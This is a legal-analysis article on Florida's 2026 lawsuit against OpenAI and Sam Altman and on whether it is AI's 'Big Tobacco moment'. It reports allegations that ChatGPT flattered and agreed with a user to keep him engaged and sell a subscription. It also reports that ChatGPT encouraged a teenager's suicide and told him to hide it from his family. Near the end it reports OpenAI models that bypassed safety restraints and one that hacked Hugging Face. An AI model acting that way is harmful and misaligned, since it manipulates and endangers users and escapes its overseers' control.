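# Florida v. OpenAI and the Big Tobacco Comparison

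## The Florida lawsuit and the tobacco comparison

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed the suit in state circuit court in Highlands County against five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges, in ten counts under Florida law, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, while knowing that it could give dangerous advice and encourage self-harm. Florida wants damages, civil penalties and court orders to change how OpenAI sells and runs the chatbot. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company is adding safeguards for minors, including a tool that predicts a user's age, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against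 OpenAI and its CEO*.

Within days, journalists were asking whether this was AI's "Big Tobacco moment". The phrase refers to the 1990s, when almost every US state sued the large cigarette makers. Most of the states settled in 1998. People who use the phrase have in mind a sequence in which many states sue one industry, its internal documents come out, and it pays large sums and changes its conduct. Mak (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its ‘Big Tobacco’ moment*, stressed the payments and the limits on cigarette marketing. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* emphasized the documents. According to that article, the danger of smoking was already common knowledge, and the states won because they could show that the companies had known the risks, suppressed the evidence and sold cigarettes as safe.

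Uthmeier has explicitly asked for the final step in that sequence. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* reports that when he announced the suit, he said OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program". Whether he can achieve that depends on a few legal ideas, most of them much older than chatbots.

### Suing for the public

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who can sue companies on behalf of the public as well as defend the state. Families who sue chatbot companies seek compensation for their own losses. Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow is suing OpenAI because she believes ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. She has to connect ChatGPT with that one death. Uthmeier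 cites the same shooting as one example of a danger to Floridians at large, and the Florida Attorney General's Office claims "wide discretion" to decide when the public interest calls for a suit. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families in social media and chatbot cases, told Mak that Florida's attorney general has a statutory power, which private lawyers lack, to act for the whole population.

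Family lawsuits and state lawsuits can also end differently. In January 2026 Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play companions and fictional characters, and Google agreed to settle suits by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Associated Press (2026) reported that the court papers did not disclose the terms. Such an agreement ends the family's case but changes the product only if the family negotiated for that, and outsiders can't tell whether these families did. A state that wins at trial gets a public judgment and can ask for an order that covers every user in the state.

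### What Florida would have to prove

Four of the ten counts rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), a consumer protection law that forbids businesses to mislead or mistreat their customers. Florida's courts define a deceptive act as a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. A practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to customers.

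If OpenAI advertises to parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default, and it doesn't, the advertisement can be a violation under the wording of the test even if the state never finds a teenager who was physically harmed. A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation can count as wilful even if the company didn't know its conduct was unfair or deceptive, as long as it should have known.

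Negligence is carelessness that causes foreseeable harm. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused an injury. Florida alleges, for instance, that OpenAI spent one week evaluating the safety of GPT-4o, the model the state links to several of the deaths in its complaint, when the evaluation needed months. A jury would have to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

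Under strict liability, a maker is liable for a defective product however careful it was. If a chatbot coached a depressed teenager towards suicide, the company could be liable even after months of conscientious testing. But the rule covers products, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. It made that argument in October 2026, when it urged a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

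A design defect is a danger that lies in how a product was designed, rather than a fault in a single item. One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. If a company trains its chatbot on what pleases people, any user who describes a delusion or a plan for suicide may get warm agreement. Florida makes several arguments that ChatGPT's design is defective: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its dangers outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have built it more safely. The Florida Attorney General's Office is still vague about what the safer design would be. It mainly suggests a chatbot without the harmful features, plus more safety testing, and at trial it would probably need to describe a specific design that works.

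A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the maker told its users. For example, a company might sell a flattering chatbot without telling parents that some teenagers come to depend on it. A prominent warning could answer that claim without changing the flattery, so plaintiffs usually bring a design-defect claim as well.

The broadest of Florida's claims is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as public health. Typical examples are a blocked road and a factory that pollutes a town's air. Florida argues that ChatGPT similarly damages health and safety across the state, for example by encouraging self-harm among teenagers, and that a court should order OpenAI to end the damage and pay for it. Public nuisance appeals to states because they can sue over the condition of a whole community without building the case around one injured customer. The main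 objection to the claim is its breadth. Florida defines a nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", which would cover a great many popular products.

### How a chatbot answers, and why it matters who wrote the words

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings called parameters. During training, OpenAI feeds the program enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters until it predicts well what comes next. Human trainers then score or correct its replies, and OpenAI adjusts the parameters further to make the kind of reply they prefer more likely. When a user types a question, the model calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The input also includes the user's earlier messages and details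 that ChatGPT has saved from past conversations, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers.

A social network, by contrast, handles text that its users have already written. The company stores each post, shows it to other people and decides how prominently to show it.

Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content posted by others, depends on that difference. If a stranger posts instructions for self-harm on a forum, the injured family can sue the stranger but generally not the forum. Jane Bambauer, a professor of media law at the University of Florida, told Mak that this reasoning fails for a chatbot because "there's just no other party to sue". That seems right for text the model composes, but it is less clear when ChatGPT searches the web and repeats what it finds, because someone else wrote those words.

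Even without Section 230, OpenAI could invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish or restrict speech through either statutes or court judgments. An order that forbade ChatGPT to explain how a handgun works would keep lawful information from millions of people who mean no harm, and OpenAI could fairly call that censorship. Florida could reply that it is challenging the design of a product, or that the output of a probability calculation is nobody's expression. Mak notes that courts haven't agreed on how the amendment applies even to the design of social media. The widow in the Florida State case is now arguing in federal court over how it applies to chatbots.

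The First Amendment does not protect misleading claims that a company makes to sell something, and Section 230 does not cover statements that the company wrote itself. So the part of Florida's case about OpenAI's safety statements to parents avoids most of the dispute over whether either law protects the chatbot's answers.

### What happens before a trial

The parties first fought over which court should hear the case. Defendants can move some suits from state court to federal court, a step called removal. By July 2026, Florida's suit was before federal judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, and the state was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*).

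Part of the argument was about preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. If Congress set a national safety standard for chatbots and barred the states from adding to it, a Florida court could not hold OpenAI to a stricter one. Congress had passed no such standard when Florida sued. Under a rarer doctrine, complete preemption, federal law takes over a subject so fully that courts treat a state claim as a federal one. In September the federal court found that this doctrine did not apply and sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The ruling doesn't stop OpenAI from raising ordinary preemption as a defence in the state court in Highlands County, most obviously against the count that takes its standard from the federal law on children's online privacy.

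On 28 September, Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while the case is undecided. The order would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). It would also stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. A judge normally weighs how likely the state is to win and whether waiting for the trial would do harm that money could not repair.

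Florida also argues, unusually, that the defendants have themselves publicly endorsed restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This may embarrass OpenAI, but a general call for regulation does not amount to consent to this particular order. *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) treats the motion as a test of how far states can restrict AI companies while the federal government declines to. No ruling on the motion was known as of early December.

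Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Florida could demand the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed whether GPT-4o was ready for release. It needs such evidence because the Florida Attorney General's Office asserts personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads the rest "upon information and belief". Much of its account of Altman's conduct comes from a *New Yorker* article and from testimony in other cases. The Next Web argues that the tobacco analogy would stop being a metaphor if discovery turned up proof that OpenAI's leaders understood the risks before release. Such proof would certainly make the analogy much closer, but it would only establish what the company knew, and Florida would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

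Florida's case looks much like the tobacco cases in form, but it may lack the facts that made them succeed. A cigarette is much the same for everyone who smokes it, while ChatGPT writes a new answer in every conversation. Many of those answers are useful, and OpenAI can argue that the Constitution protects them as speech, which cigarettes are not. The comparison therefore depends on which features made the tobacco strategy work and whether a chatbot case has them.

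## What Florida accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of

All ten counts in Florida's 83-page complaint rest on the same allegations. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly sold an unsafe chatbot as safe, and that it did so because it was rushing out new versions with rivals close behind. The Florida Attorney General's Office opens the complaint with OpenAI's web page for parents and responds, "Not so." Its lawyers, who include some from the private firm Keller Postman, set out their facts in the first 171 numbered paragraphs and attach all of them to every count, so readers often have to work out which facts support which claim.

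Florida's lawyers never mention tobacco or cigarettes, and the comparison forms no part of their legal argument. But they write about addiction, children and a company that kept quiet about dangers it knew of, all themes familiar from the cigarette suits. They bring no claim under federal law and cite federal statutes only to show what public policy is. They also disclaim any federal claim that a court might read into the text. Within weeks, that disclaimer was central to a dispute over which court should hear the case.

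### The product that Florida describes

Part of the complaint is an ordinary consumer claim about product quality. OpenAI's advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that the advertisements fail to mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. It points to bad tax advice and to lawyers whom courts fined for citing cases ChatGPT invented. This part of the case doesn't depend on anyone's death, and it may be easier to prove than the rest. OpenAI will probably answer that the chat window has long carried a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

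Florida's more serious allegations are about ChatGPT's design. The state argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep people talking, because long conversations supply training data and sell subscriptions. The main example is sycophancy. Allan Brooks, who never finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. It assured him that he was close to a historic discovery and told him he needed the paid version to work it out, so he bought it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later reviewed the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%.

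Florida says the flattery was deliberate, but it could also be an unplanned result of training on what pleases people. The difference matters a great deal for a gross negligence claim, where the state of mind of OpenAI's leaders counts, but hardly matters for a design-defect claim, which depends on how dangerous the product was.

The state also objects to ChatGPT's human-like manner. The chatbot calls itself "I", writes as if it had feelings and describes itself as a friend. Florida argues that users, especially young ones, confide more in something that seems to be a person. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations, switched on by default. Florida says this made the false friendship more convincing and reinforced whatever the user had already told the chatbot.

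Florida's last accusation is that ChatGPT's age checks are weak. The state alleges that the free version had none and that the paid version asked for an age without verifying it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but they work only if the child's account is linked to a parent's, and even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations". In its public response to the suit, OpenAI addressed this complaint by promising safeguards for minors. Better checks could weaken the case for a court order, which would govern OpenAI's future conduct, but they would do less against a claim for damages, which depends on how ChatGPT worked when the harm occurred.

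The complaint lists more than a dozen people whose conversations with ChatGPT allegedly preceded a death, an attack or a breakdown. The best known of the Florida cases is the fatal shooting at Florida State University, which also injured six people. The state alleges that the accused gunman, a student there, discussed notoriety, the campus and his gun with ChatGPT before the attack. The complaint also describes Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with the chatbot. Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him, helped him plan his death and advised him to hide the signs from his family.

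The state took most of both accounts from the families' lawsuits, so they are secondhand allegations, at least until Florida obtains the chat logs itself. Many of the other events took place outside Florida, in places such as Texas, Maine and British Columbia. The complaint expressly places only two of the fatal attacks in Florida: the shooting, and the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Events outside the state may help show that OpenAI should have recognized a danger, but Florida can hardly collect damages for a death in Canada.

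### Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices

FDUTPA applies only to "trade or commerce", and many people use ChatGPT without paying. The Florida Attorney General's Office argues that free users compensate OpenAI with their data, because OpenAI trains its models on their conversations. The lack of payment shouldn't be much of an obstacle for the state, because the statute also covers advertising, offering or providing a service, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise".

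In the first count, for unfair practices, Florida lists ten things OpenAI did or failed to do, including offering ChatGPT without proper age verification, testing it too little and giving it features that promote compulsive use. The state relies partly on a three-part test from Florida case law. The injury to consumers must be substantial, the practice's benefits must not outweigh the injury, and consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid it. Florida argues consumers couldn't avoid the dangers because OpenAI never disclosed them.

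Florida asserts that ChatGPT's harms outweigh its benefits, but it says much less about the benefits and doesn't try to measure them. OpenAI can call many satisfied users as witnesses. It is hard to argue that ChatGPT as a whole does more harm than good, so the state would do better to compare the harms and benefits of a particular practice. For example, it could much more easily argue that letting ten-year-olds use ChatGPT without a parent's knowledge does more harm than good.

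The second count alleges unconscionable practices, a concept borrowed from contract law. Florida has to prove that users had no meaningful choice and that the terms were unreasonably favourable to the company. For the first, it pleads that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and that children can't bargain over them. Almost every website offers its terms this way. For the second, it repeats its allegations that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out safeguards. These are objections to the product, and the state doesn't quote any contract term that it considers unfair. This looks like the weakest of the four consumer protection counts.

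The third count, for deception, is stronger because it concerns statements that OpenAI chose to publish. Florida says the company deceived consumers by assuring them that ChatGPT was safe, exaggerating what it could do, making it seem to have human qualities, claiming to have tested it adequately and leaving out warnings. Courts usually treat vague boasts as harmless sales talk, and OpenAI can argue that its description of safety as "core to our mission" is one. "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, and a parent might well rely on it. Florida's claim about human qualities is more doubtful, because few adults would take a chatbot's "I" to mean that a person is typing, though a child might.

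The fourth count is based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Under FDUTPA, a company that breaks another law against unfair or deceptive practices also breaks FDUTPA. Florida therefore has to prove a COPPA violation, even though it isn't suing under COPPA.

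Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT, that a child can open an account with a false date of birth, and that OpenAI collects data as soon as anyone begins a conversation, even before they create an account. But COPPA covers a service for a general audience only if the operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child. Florida infers that knowledge largely from widespread reports that children use chatbots. OpenAI can reply that knowing some users must be children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. Florida could also try to show that parts of ChatGPT are directed at children, because COPPA applies to such services without proof of actual knowledge. The complaint already alleges that OpenAI advertised several functions as suitable for children.

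### Carelessness, defects and missing warnings

In the negligence count, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to design ChatGPT safely, test it properly and warn people about it. The state's most detailed allegations concern GPT-4o's one-week safety evaluation. It alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. An unnamed employee complained that colleagues "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

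A jury could easily understand this as carelessness, but the complaint doesn't fully connect it to harm in Florida. The state alleges that Raine, Brooks and three others used GPT-4o, but it doesn't say which model the accused Florida State gunman used. If he used a different model, the strongest evidence of carelessness would have little to do with the best-known death in the state. Florida also refers to "severe economic costs" without specifying, for instance, what it spent on hospital care or policing.

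To prove gross negligence rather than mere carelessness, Florida must show that OpenAI consciously disregarded a serious danger to other people's lives or safety. The state relies on the allegation that Altman pushed through the release of GPT-4o even though the company's own scientists had urged caution. If Florida proves this, it could win punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Florida law generally requires plaintiffs to present some evidence to the court before they may claim punitive damages, which is probably why the state only "reserves the right" to them in this count.

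In the strict liability count for defective design, Florida argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to "proactively provide suggestions about self-harm or violence". The wording of the chat logs could be decisive, because OpenAI would find it much harder to compare ChatGPT to a library or a search engine if it suggested the next step in a dangerous plan without being asked, rather than only answering users' questions.

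Other parts of the design claim are less convincing. Florida counts human extinction among the risks it weighs against ChatGPT's benefits, because OpenAI's leaders have warned of it. But their warning concerns AI far more powerful than the chatbot Floridians were using. The state also has to describe a safer design, and one of its suggestions is that OpenAI should have kept its safety research teams. That may well have been wise, but it is a decision about how to run the company and has little to do with how the chatbot should work.

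To prove failure to warn, Florida must show that OpenAI knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning. It alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or that teenagers could become addicted to it. Florida would also need to show that a warning could have made a difference. A warning might have influenced a parent deciding whether to let a teenager use ChatGPT, but it seems unlikely to have stopped someone already planning a shooting. This count therefore fits cases like Raine's much better than the attack at Florida State.

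### Fraud and public nuisance

Fraudulent misrepresentation is the only count that does not name Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office bases it on OpenAI's statements that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default and that safety is a core part of the company's mission. The deception count covers much the same statements, but fraud is harder to prove. Florida must normally show that the company made a false statement about something important, knew it was false and intended people to act on it, and that people relied on it and suffered harm.

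Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" is a negligence standard and wouldn't be enough for fraud. The Florida Attorney General's Office went further when it announced the suit in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, accusing the company of "knowingly" releasing ChatGPT and "suppressing internal safety warnings". If Florida can prove that, the fraud count becomes much stronger, but the state would still have to find parents or teenagers who relied on OpenAI's statements. The complaint names none. It also doesn't say when OpenAI first promised that ChatGPT was safe by default, which matters because a promise made after an injury can't have caused it.

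The public nuisance count depends heavily on the other nine, because the unreasonable conduct Florida alleges in it is the conduct described in those counts. Florida pleads a public right to "public health, safety, and peace" and lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline among the results of the nuisance. OpenAI can answer that these are injuries to individuals, however many, who can each sue separately. If a judge dismissed most of the other counts, the nuisance claim would probably be at risk too.

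### Why Altman is a defendant

A chief executive is not automatically liable for the company's wrongs, so Florida has to show that Altman himself took part in the wrongful conduct or directed it. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that he personally chose which features went into ChatGPT, and that he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the harmful behaviour. Most chief executives control and approve a great deal, so general statements of this kind won't do much to help prove that he is personally liable.

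The allegation about GPT-4o is more useful. According to the complaint, Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time to test the model. This was a specific decision about a model that several people named in the complaint used, and if the allegation is true, it could support personal liability for negligence. Florida gives no source for it, and the footnote that follows supports only an employee's remark about the launch party. The state will need emails or testimony to show that Altman refused the extra time and what he knew about the risks when he did.

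The complaint also devotes 31 paragraphs to Altman's career, from his first company, Loopt, to his dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023 and his return a few days later. Former colleagues accuse him of lying to them repeatedly. The legal value of this material is uncertain, because courts generally don't let a party use someone's character to prove what he did on a particular occasion, and most of the alleged lies were told to directors and colleagues, not to consumers in Florida. A few episodes are more relevant because they concern safety reviews that Altman allegedly misdescribed or tried to avoid, which could help show that he knew what the reviews were for.

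Florida may first have to show that its courts have jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California. Florida courts generally decline jurisdiction over an out-of-state officer for work done elsewhere on the company's behalf, except in cases of fraud or other intentional wrongs. The state alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated" in deceptive conduct that reached Florida. Its argument would be simpler if it had named him in the fraud count.

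### The investigations before the suit

Uthmeier began with an investigation, which he announced on X on 9 April 2026. He said his office was "demanding answers" about OpenAI activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He therefore publicly stated a conclusion about the shooting before he had the answers.

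*AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that the inquiry soon widened to possible criminal charges. Also in April, the office issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, for OpenAI's training materials and internal policies, according to *Florida AG goes after OpenAI, blames ChatGPT for deadly fallout* (Hoodline, 2026). The title of PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues* indicates that the criminal investigation was still running when the state filed its civil suit on 1 June. As of early December, there was no public sign of criminal charges against OpenAI or Altman.

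It is unclear what the subpoena produced. The complaint has 128 footnotes, and none cites a document that OpenAI gave investigators. The footnotes that give a source for its allegations cite public material such as news reports, OpenAI's own pages, academic studies and other court cases, so an outsider could have written most of the complaint. OpenAI may have delivered nothing by June, or the office may have been keeping the criminal evidence separate.

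In the civil suit, Florida generally has to show only that its account is more likely than not, while prosecutors in a criminal case would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The two proceedings can also interfere with each other. While criminal charges remain possible, Altman could refuse to answer questions in the civil case if the answers might incriminate him. A company has no such right, so OpenAI would still have to hand over its documents. If the tobacco comparison depends on those documents, Altman's silence would inconvenience Florida but probably not defeat its case.

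### Ten weeks in federal court

OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July. Federal courts mainly hear civil disputes between citizens of different states and disputes that arise under federal law. OpenAI couldn't use the first category because the law doesn't count a state as a citizen, so it had to argue that the case arose under federal law, even though the complaint disclaimed all federal claims.

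Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI chose the children's privacy count, arguing that it brought the whole case under federal jurisdiction. The company also argued that applying COPPA to AI research services was a novel question. The Supreme Court allows federal courts to hear a few state-law claims that depend on a disputed and important point of federal law, and the novelty argument seems designed to fit that exception.

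Florida asked Judge Aileen Cannon on 10 July to send the case back to state court. According to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), the state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and described the removal as an attempt at delay. Breckenridge reported the state's argument that it was neither suing under COPPA nor seeking relief under it, and that the alleged privacy violations were only one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims. Florida also wanted OpenAI to pay its legal costs, arguing that the company had no reasonable basis for the removal.

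OpenAI's position was stronger than "preposterous" suggests. Florida made the privacy allegations a separate count, which can't succeed unless OpenAI violated a federal statute, and a single federal claim can be enough to bring related state claims into federal court. But Florida specified in its complaint that it wasn't using the power COPPA gives state attorneys general to enforce the law in federal court. If any state claim that borrows a federal standard counted as a federal claim, plaintiffs would have little control over where they sue, and many ordinary consumer cases would end up in federal court.

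Cannon sided with the state. Mealey's reported on 10 September that she had concluded the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law. She did not decide whether OpenAI had violated COPPA, and a state judge in Highlands County may now have to decide how that federal law applies to a chatbot. OpenAI is unlikely to overturn the decision, because federal law bars most appeals against orders that send a case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction.

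If OpenAI raises ordinary preemption in state court, it can cite a provision of COPPA that bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with the act. Florida has a fair answer, because under this count OpenAI would have to do what COPPA already requires.

### Why the state court matters

Florida has demanded a jury trial. It could have had a jury in federal court too, but in state court the jurors will normally come from Highlands County, a largely rural part of central Florida. They would decide questions such as whether OpenAI acted reasonably and what an ordinary consumer expects from a chatbot. Local opinion could influence their answers, which OpenAI, a San Francisco company, might not welcome. The judge would decide whether to issue an injunction and what it should contain.

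The choice of court also matters because several of Florida's claims would extend old legal ideas to a new kind of product. A federal judge has to predict how Florida's highest court would rule and is often reluctant to expand state law. A state judge can do so more freely, and Florida's appeals courts can then decide the question for later cases.

Tom's Hardware compares Florida with New Mexico, which kept its suit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, out of federal court. By August 2026 New Mexico had won a $375 million jury penalty and a $567 million order to repair a public nuisance. These results show how much a state can win in its own courts, but they don't show that New Mexico would have lost in federal court.

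Florida's request for a temporary injunction came less than three weeks after the news of Cannon's ruling. As of early December there was no public sign of a formal answer to the complaint, a motion to dismiss, an appeal or a trial date. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists the case as "under deliberation" and records only the original filing and the injunction request. It leaves out the removal and the remand, so it may omit other filings too.

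In the private suits over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI argues that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals misuse factual information, Law360 reported in October. OpenAI will probably make the same argument if it moves to dismiss Florida's case, and the judge will have to decide whether the state would have a valid claim if all its allegations were true. The argument fits the shooting well but Raine's death less well, because his family complains more about encouragement than about facts. It has almost no bearing on the advertisements or the collection of children's data. OpenAI could therefore defeat every claim about the shooting and still face a trial over what it told parents.

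## Who accepts the tobacco comparison and who rejects it

Two articles from the week after Florida sued framed the debate. POLITICO published Mak's on 6 June 2026, and The Next Web published the other on 8 June under nearly the same headline.

Mak claims only that the legal strategy states used against tobacco, and plaintiffs then used against social media, has now reached chatbots, and that AI companies are worried about it. He also points out that the comparison is weaker on the science, because scientists have tied cigarettes to cancer far more firmly than they have tied social media to poor mental health, and they have studied chatbots even less.

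The Next Web is more confident, treating a legal reckoning for AI as certain and only its extent as in doubt. It argues that AI companies have fewer defences than social media companies because their chatbots generate the text themselves, and it counts more than 20 lawsuits against OpenAI alone. It also cites Senator Ed Markey, who said in March that Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment had arrived, though it acknowledges that he was talking about social media.

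### Three corrections

Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January, before Uthmeier sued OpenAI, so Mak is wrong to call Uthmeier the first attorney general to sue a chatbot company over harm to users' mental health. AI Directory's *Lawsuits, regulators treat AI chatbots like unsafe products* describes the Kentucky case as a consumer protection suit, and consumer protection law is also one of Florida's main legal tools.

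The Next Web says courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but it names no such ruling. The best-known chatbot decision, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, didn't reject a Section 230 defence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of a Florida mother's claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected it, according to Courthouse News. In *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, Rinkerman (2026) says Conway also ruled that the app could count as a product, but stresses that a ruling this early doesn't establish that the mother's allegations are true. The Next Web may have been thinking of social media cases. Mak reports that some lower courts have held in those cases that Section 230 doesn't cover claims about a platform's design.

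The Next Web also says, incorrectly, that both jury verdicts of March 2026 went against Meta and Google. The $6 million California verdict was against Meta and Google's YouTube, but the $375 million New Mexico verdict was against Meta alone.

### The case for the comparison

Few of Florida's supporters mention tobacco. The psychiatrist Allen Frances makes the comparison most clearly in *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, where he hopes that lawsuits can tame AI companies as they tamed the tobacco and drug industries. His evidence is the two March verdicts, neither of which involved a chatbot.

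Uthmeier's accusation is much the same as the one the states made against the cigarette companies, though he does not name those companies. In the Florida Attorney General's Office announcement of the suit, he said that OpenAI and Altman "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and "put children at great risk". He also said, "I hope and expect other states will follow," according to Mak, Atterbury and Kanu in *Florida files first state lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

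The best version of this argument is about how the company behaved, so it doesn't require chatbots to be as deadly as cigarettes. If OpenAI's staff warned that a model was unsafe and the company kept telling parents it was safe for teenagers, then parents relied on the only party that knew about the warnings. Parents can't inspect a language model themselves, and the state can sue on behalf of all of them.

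Matthew Bergman, the lawyer for families, told Mak that social media companies "had a 15-year run of addicting and harming kids" before the public noticed. He hopes that suing early will let the AI industry correct itself, so that it never has a Big Tobacco moment. This is a good reason not to wait, but it means suing before researchers have measured the harm and before many internal documents have come out. The states that beat the tobacco companies had plenty of both kinds of evidence.

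Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who is suing Elon Musk's AI company xAI, thinks chatbot cases may need less research. She told Mak that an injury can be easier to link to a chatbot than to a social network. Her example is a teenager who treats a chatbot as a therapist and dies moments after it talks him into suicide. The chat transcript would be powerful evidence because it would show what the chatbot told him, but a jury would still have to decide whether he would have died anyway.

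The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, supports the suit on simpler grounds. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) praises Florida, urges other states to use their existing powers and says "No law has an AI exemption." It doesn't mention tobacco and doesn't need to, because a state can sue under ordinary consumer and privacy law if a company misleads customers or collects children's data unlawfully.

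Uthmeier wanted other states to sue OpenAI, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. This is the best evidence so far that a campaign by many states, like the one against tobacco, is possible. But the eight states coordinated, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages, so their suits are weaker evidence than eight independent decisions would be. Bernard and Hendrix also compare the claims to those the states had recently settled with Meta. Social media is probably a more useful model for the lawyers than tobacco.

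### The case against it

The fullest objection comes from Tyler Tone of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) argues that most chatbot answers are like a passage in a book or advice from a stranger, and that courts have rarely held anyone liable for either. In Tone's view, readers can weigh an idea and reject it, whereas the law makes manufacturers responsible for accelerator pedals because drivers can't check them for hidden faults.

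Tone is most persuasive on how liability would affect everybody else. An AI developer can't review millions of answers in advance the way a newspaper can review every sentence before printing it, so a developer afraid of lawsuits would probably stop its chatbot from discussing whole subjects. Tone expects developers to cut practical help first, such as advice on a possible cavity, bathroom cleaning chemicals or a leaky roof. The limits on cigarette marketing did no comparable harm, because smokers didn't depend on cigarettes for information.

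He accepts that some cases are harder. A chatbot that coaches someone through a specific crime is less like a book, and an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers causes tangible damage, which ordinary injury law already covers. Florida has since moved towards the second kind of case. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the state's September request for an injunction describes OpenAI models that bypassed safety restraints and one that hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

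Other critics think Conway was wrong to refuse, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Libertarian Guide's *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* argues that Florida obviously couldn't ban ChatGPT from criticizing Governor Ron DeSantis. This is a good reason not to put chatbots entirely outside the First Amendment, but it doesn't show that every answer is protected. Bergman doubts that the output of a program with no intent to express anything is speech at all. He told Mak that even if it is, the law doesn't protect someone who shouts "jump" at a suicidal person on a cliff.

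OpenAI's narrower defence concerns what ChatGPT told the accused Florida State gunman. A company spokesman said the chatbot gave facts widely available online and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Law360 reported that OpenAI has since repeated the point about factual information in court.

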